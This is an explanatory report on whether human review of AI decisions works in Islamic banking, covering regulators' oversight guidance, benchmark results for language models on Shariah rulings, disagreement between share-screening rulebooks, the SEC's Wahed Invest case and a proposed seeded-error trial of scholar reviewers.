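Pakistan expects to issue its first AI guidelines for banks by March 2027. The draft covers AI agents and gives customers access to human review of AI decisions, according to Arab News' *Pakistan central bank to issue AI banking rules by March 2027*. The country's constitution calls for an end to riba, as far as practicable, by January 2028, so many more products may soon need both Shariah review and human review of AI decisions.

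The UAE has the most specific guidance on human oversight. The Central Bank of the UAE's *CBUAE issues guidance note to protect consumers* states that the bank's note of 11 February 2026 covers all licensed financial institutions, so the note applies to Islamic banks. Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector* describes the note as non-binding. The note recommends human oversight particularly where a decision has significant implications for consumers. People may approve each decision or monitor the system, but firms should leave people out only for "low-risk, non-material processes".

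An Islamic bank could easily misjudge what is material. A $100 purification payment is a trivial financial risk, but a customer who chose the service to avoid forbidden income may care more about it than about a $500 market loss. The bank should therefore have its scholars rate the Shariah risk of each process separately from its financial risk.

The note also says customers can ask for a human review and challenge an AI-driven decision. If an app refuses to finance the café owner's cloud subscription because her income is too low, a credit officer can review the refusal. But if it refuses because the bank can't possess a subscription, the bank needs to send her appeal to someone qualified to answer it rather than a credit officer.

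## Evidence on whether human review works in Islamic fintech

No published study seems to have measured how often Shariah scholars catch an AI system's mistakes. The existing evidence is indirect. Researchers have tested what AI gets wrong about Islamic law and how often screening rules contradict each other, and have interviewed scholars about their views on AI. There is also one enforcement case, against a robo-adviser that advertised its Shariah compliance but had no written procedures to ensure it.

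### How often AI gets Islamic rulings wrong

*SAHM* (Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) presents 14,380 items for training and testing AI on Arabic finance. Some are questions about AAOIFI's standards or about fatwas from 13 official websites in seven Arab countries. Others come from accounting and business exams, or require a model to summarise a financial report, judge its tone or explain what caused an event.

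The study covered 20 models. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the right ruling from four options 92% of the time, and GPT-5 91%. When the models had to write the ruling themselves, an AI judge marked their answers out of ten. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 9.2, Claude Opus 4.5 8.8 and GPT-5 8.1, while several small open models scored below 3. Other Gemini models had helped draft the questions and mark the answers, which may have favoured Gemini 3 Flash, although two human experts who marked 200 answers largely agreed with the judge.

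Individual rulings can be unsafe to use even when the average score is high. An answer about murabaha could earn eight marks for a clear explanation and still leave out the condition that the bank must own the car before selling it.

Elmahjub and colleagues set a harder test in IslamicLegalBench. Its 718 questions come from 38 legal texts, written over 1,200 years by jurists of seven schools. The easiest questions are about who wrote a book. Others require a model to list the conditions of a contract, explain the reason for a rule or apply it to new facts. They also wrote 51 questions based on false assumptions, to test whether the models would reject those assumptions. The table gives each model's results when it was first given some worked examples.

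| Model | Fully correct | Hallucination | False assumptions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 21% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 19% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 28% | 8% |
| Grok-4 | 62% | 28% | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54% | 34% | 61% |
| Qwen3 235B | 49% | 38% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47% | 32% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33% | 59% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 57% | 73% |

Elmahjub and colleagues count every wrong answer as a "hallucination", as well as partly right answers with invented details, so the column doesn't show how often a model made up a source.

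One question, about salam (the advance sale of goods such as wheat), included the false assumption that the jurist Abu Hanifa required the contract to specify eight things. The correct number is six. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false number and supplied a list. A bank product manager who misremembered a rule could get a confident answer that confirms the mistake, then pass it to the Shariah board as research.

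The models were better at explaining rules than at stating them exactly. GPT-5 correctly explained the reason for a rule 78% of the time, but listed a contract's conditions correctly only 47% of the time. It also declined to answer only about one question in 1,000, so refusals would almost never help a reviewer identify questions the model could not answer correctly.

These models answered from memory, whereas a bank would probably have its system search AAOIFI's standards first. That should help, but it doesn't remove the problem. Elmahjub and colleagues cite an earlier study of American legal research tools that search for sources before answering. In that study, one tool still hallucinated on 17% of questions and another on 33%.

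The models in both tests are also out of date. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon as the three best models, and nobody seems to have published results for them on Islamic finance. They probably do better than the models tested. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) cites a multiple-choice test of Islamic knowledge on which scores rose with each newer model, from 40% for GPT-3.5 to 60% for GPT-4, 77% for GPT-4o and 90% for GPT-5.

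### Checking a ruling that sounds right

*Right Frame, Wrong Rule* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 304 finance questions, each with one correct answer under Islamic rules and another under Western ones. If a borrower pays late, for example, AAOIFI's rules require the penalty to go to charity, while American rules let the lender charge late fees and interest. Each question also had a wrong Islamic answer that sounded authentic but contained two or three errors an expert should notice.

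When the customer asked for a Shariah-compliant option, the larger open models chose an Islamic answer 97% of the time, but 57% to 66% of those choices were wrong. The most capable models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, did not lose as much accuracy. A reviewer who checked only that the answer mentioned AAOIFI and avoided interest would have approved most of the open models' mistakes.

False evidence makes a wrong ruling more persuasive. In a sample of 500 wrong answers from *SAHM*, fabricated evidence was the main fault in 11.4%. One model declared a permitted transaction forbidden and misquoted a saying of the Prophet in support. The percentage is much lower across all answers, including correct ones. The scores didn't measure whether the sources in the other answers were correct, so a ruling could score well and still cite a clause that doesn't exist.

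Checking a citation can take far longer than inventing one. If a draft ruling cites six sources and a scholar needs ten minutes to find and read each passage, checking one draft takes an hour, and checking 30 takes most of a working week. False citations are the slowest to check because the scholar has to be sure that the passage is nowhere in the book, and the edition of AAOIFI's standards used for *SAHM* is 1,264 pages long.

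Software can confirm that each quoted passage exists and link to it, while the scholar still has to judge whether the passage supports the ruling. But neither check will find a missing condition. If a draft lists five of Abu Hanifa's six requirements for a salam contract and cites all five accurately, only someone who knows there should be six, or who reads the original, will notice the omission. GPT-5's results suggest that this kind of error is common.

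In *SAHM*, the models' answers were also much longer than the fatwas, most often about 300 words compared with about 50. A bank could give reviewers less to read by requiring a short ruling with numbered conditions and a quotation for each.

Akbar and colleagues put everyday religious questions to six AI systems from Australia and the United Kingdom. The answers mostly agreed in meaning, but their references differed noticeably. None of the questions concerned finance, but a bank's chatbot could vary its sources in the same way. A scholar's check of the references in one customer's answer would then not cover those in another's.

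Whether human review reduces errors depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a scholar corrects 60% of faulty rulings and wrongly changes 10% of sound ones. If 32 of 100 drafts are faulty, which is roughly GPT-5's result in IslamicLegalBench, her review cuts the errors from 32 to about 20. If a newer model gets only five wrong, her review raises the errors from five to about 12.

### When there is no single right answer

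The correct answer in share screening depends on which rulebook the adviser has chosen, whereas a scholar reviewing a murabaha ruling can at least look for the correct rule. In *When Values-Based Screens Disagree*, Qadi, Sharma and Medda (2026) applied seven rulebooks to American shares for every month from 1999 to 2024. Among companies in permitted businesses, the share failed all seven in 46% of cases, passed all seven in 18%, and passed some but not others in the remaining 36%.

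That figure includes a rough test for forbidden income that many companies fail under every rulebook. The rulebooks gave different results in 47% of cases when companies were screened only on debt, cash and similar ratios.

Classifications also change often, especially when a rule divides debt by the company's current market value:

| Rulebook | Debt divided by | Shares changing status each month | New failures explained by the denominator alone |
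|---|---|---|---|
| AAOIFI | Current market value | 3.4% | 66% |
| MSCI's market-value series | 36-month average market value | 1.5% | 27% |
| Malaysia's Securities Commission | Total assets | 1.2% | 7% |
| FTSE | Total assets | 1.1% | 8% |

In 39% of the new failures under AAOIFI's rule, only the company's share price had changed, not its accounts or number of shares. Half of the failures explained by the denominator alone reversed within three months, compared with 11% of those caused by a change in debt or another accounting figure.

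The averaging period affects how often shares change status much more than the exact debt limit does. With the limit fixed at 30%, a 24-month average cut monthly changes of status from 2.5% of shares to 1.0%. Raising the limit from 30% to 33% of current market value made no difference. However, averaging also lets a company in real trouble keep its approval for longer, and scholars have to decide whether that is acceptable.

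For a robo-adviser that follows 1,000 shares, AAOIFI's rule would produce about 34 changes of compliance status a month. A Shariah board that meets every three months would often discuss a share that had failed but had since passed again. This is another reason for the board to rule on the method and leave individual shares to staff.

Disagreement between rulebooks can also make a reviewer look more or less careful than she is. Qadi and colleagues found that rules based on market value and rules based on total assets disagreed on up to about 27% of shares. Suppose a reviewer who is used to dividing by total assets checks an adviser that follows AAOIFI, whose rule uses market value. She could overturn about a quarter of the adviser's classifications, thinking she was correcting errors, when all of these would be false reversals under the adviser's own rule.

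After the adviser has named a rulebook, its reviewers still have errors to find, such as outdated accounts or a misread debt figure. Seeded test cases should use errors of this kind. But if a customer complains that another scholar forbids one of her shares, there may be nothing to correct. The adviser should explain which rule it follows and let her sell the share if she wants to.

Qadi and colleagues reconstructed the rulebooks from published documents, so they could not reproduce the index companies' own data or their scholars' decisions on individual companies. The actual indices could disagree more or less than the study found. The study also covers only American shares.

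### What scholars and bankers say

Abdullah, Shaharuddin and colleagues (2024), in *AI applications for fiqh rulings in Islamic Banks*, held a focus group with ten members of Malaysian Shariah committees. All ten thought AI could help in their field, mainly by finding and organising sources faster, but all said it could not perform ijtihad, the independent reasoning by which a jurist reaches a new ruling. One participant thought AI would be most useful for understanding texts and less useful for judging the purposes of the law, and that it could offer only clues about present circumstances.

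The committee members worried about having to verify answers without proper references, and they doubted that AI could handle Arabic legal literature reliably. The later test results fit both concerns well.

Most of the participating scholars wanted their colleagues to use AI too, so that everyone would come to meetings with a similar level of knowledge. This could improve the discussion, but it would also make the scholars less independent of each other. If all three members of a committee have read the same AI summary and it omits a condition, the second and third votes add little protection. Citibank's three reviewers failed in much the same way. The participants also liked the idea of a shared national knowledge base, but one wrong entry in it could reach every Islamic bank in Malaysia. One member of each committee could work from the original sources instead of the AI summary or the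 shared knowledge base.

Mohd Haridan, Sheikh Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *Financial innovation in Islamic banks*, drew on interviews with 34 scholars and practitioners in Malaysia. They concluded that tools such as robo-advisers and blockchain help Shariah boards give faster and more effective assurance, however much data there is. They did not test this opinion against actual errors, and some interviewees worked in fintech, so had an interest in the technology's success.

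Both studies help show whether scholars would accept AI, but they are weak evidence of how well scholars would review its output. The focus group was small, and its members described tools that most of them had not yet used for their rulings. Loan officers and programmers have also been poor judges of their own reviewing, so there is little reason to expect scholars' confidence to be more accurate.

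Few Islamic banks have enough experience with AI to show whether human review works. On 30 October 2026 Hamza Bawazir, secretary general of the General Council for Islamic Banks and Financial Institutions, told the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah that adoption was still at an early stage in much of the industry. The council's latest survey covered 105 executives in 29 countries, according to GDN Online. Only 38% of them (about 40 people) said their institution was integrating AI with data analysis. Excel and the database language SQL remained the most common everyday tools.

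Bawazir said that Islamic banks used AI mostly for risk assessment, process automation and compliance monitoring, followed by fraud detection and credit scoring. Investment analysis was among the least common uses. A separate IFSB survey, reported by Fintech News, found that identity verification was the most common use, at 67%, followed by chatbots at 56%. Most of these systems make the same kinds of mistakes at an Islamic bank as at any other, and ordinary staff can review them. Chatbots are the main exception, because a customer may ask one whether a product is permissible.

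### The Wahed Invest case

Wahed Invest, a New York robo-adviser, markets itself as compliant with Islamic law. By March 2021 it managed $147 million for 15,161 clients. The SEC's *In the Matter of Wahed Invest LLC* (2022) describes how little the firm did to fulfill some of its promises.

Wahed told clients it would go "the extra mile to ensure your wealth is pure". It gave each client an annual purification report showing how much income to give away. But it had no written procedures for calculating those amounts or for making sure investments stayed compliant. It also had no policy requiring evidence for the religious claims in its advertising.

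An outside Shariah advisory firm periodically assessed whether the securities were compliant. But the order credits the SEC's staff, not this firm, with identifying the problems that led Wahed to improve its procedures. Wahed later replaced the firm.

Without written procedures, nobody can test whether the review works. Suppose a client's report lists $60 for her to give away. If Wahed has not written down whether to base that amount on the total forbidden income of the company she invested in or only the part paid out as dividends, a reviewer can't tell whether $60 is right, and an auditor can't plant a wrong figure to see if the reviewer notices.

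The other findings concerned conduct that could have occurred at any robo-adviser. Between September 2018 and July 2019, Wahed advertised two investment funds that did not exist and told clients that it regularly rebalanced their portfolios when it never did. In July 2019 it moved more than $13 million of their money into its own new fund without first disclosing its conflicts of interest. A scholar who checked only the list of shares would have missed all of these problems.

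The transfer also changed how Wahed chose shares. Clients had held companies from two S&P Shariah indices, which compare debt with average market value. The new fund followed a FTSE index, which compares debt with total assets. Qadi and colleagues found that results differed most between these two kinds of rule. The SEC's findings did not cover this change, but it may have mattered as much to a religious investor as the fees.

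Wahed settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It accepted a censure, paid a $300,000 penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its procedures, including those for Shariah compliance and purification. The SEC did not find that Wahed had bought forbidden shares or miscalculated any purification amount. The consultant's report is confidential, so the public may never learn whether the purification amounts were right.

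The SEC has no religious role, but it treated Wahed's religious promise like any other claim to customers, much as IFSB-31 later suggested such regulators could. In November 2024, it charged Wahed again, this time over hypothetical investment returns and paid endorsements by athletes rather than compliance with Islamic law (SEC, 2024).

Outsiders can learn only a little about the fund's review from its holdings. Qadi and colleagues compared the holdings from 2020 to 2024 with their reconstruction of FTSE's rule. When a share failed the reconstructed rule, the fund had sold it by the next quarter in 8.7% of cases, compared with 3.5% for other shares. The failing shares it kept were not necessarily forbidden, because FTSE may have classified them differently. Judging the review itself would require the fund's own records.

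### A trial with seeded errors

Elmahjub and colleagues came closest to testing scholars when they had two experts in Islamic law independently mark 140 AI answers. The experts' agreement was good, at 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They had reference answers to compare with, which a Shariah board never has, so the result shows how consistently experts can mark AI answers but not how many errors they would find unaided.

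A trial could measure this directly. Sixty Shariah committee members and internal Shariah officers would each review 40 draft rulings written by a current AI model. All the drafts would apply one named rulebook. Beforehand, three other scholars would agree on the correct answers and remove any question on which they differed. The researchers would then plant errors in four of each reviewer's drafts, such as these:

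| Seeded error | Example | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| False citation | A clause that does not exist in AAOIFI's murabaha standard | Looking up the clause |
| Real citation that doesn't fit | A genuine clause on late payment, cited to let the bank keep the penalty | Reading the passage |
| Missing condition | Five of Abu Hanifa's six requirements for a salam contract | Knowing or finding the full list |
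| Wrong rulebook | Debt divided by total assets at a bank that uses market value | Knowing the bank's own rule |
| False assumption | A question that assumes the bank may sell a car before owning it | Challenging the question |

The wrong Islamic answers in *Right Frame, Wrong Rule* would be a good source of further errors, because experts have already confirmed that they are plausible but wrong.

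Each error should appear in the AI drafts given to only some of the scholars, so that the researchers can compare how scholars treat the sound and faulty versions of the same ruling. Half of the scholars would see the AI's draft immediately. The other half would first write a one-line answer of their own, to test whether this protects them from automation bias.

Each group of 30 scholars would review drafts containing a total of 120 planted errors. If a group caught 60% of them, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, or somewhat more because some scholars are better reviewers than others. The 36 unaltered drafts per scholar would be used to measure the false reversal rate. At 15 minutes a draft, the trial would take 600 hours of reviewing, or ten hours per scholar.

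Ten hours is too short to show how well reviewers check after a year of mostly correct drafts, and one error in ten is probably more than a good system makes. A few banks could continue the trial in their normal work, planting one error in every 100 drafts and removing it before the draft reaches a customer. The researchers should also report results for committee members and internal officers separately, since the officers are likely to do most of the daily checking.

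Malaysia would be a practical place to start such a trial, because its Islamic banks already have Shariah committees and its central bank could ask them to take part. Committee members in Abdullah et al.'s focus group said their colleagues would want to see a track record before using AI, and the trial would give them one for both the AI and its reviewers.
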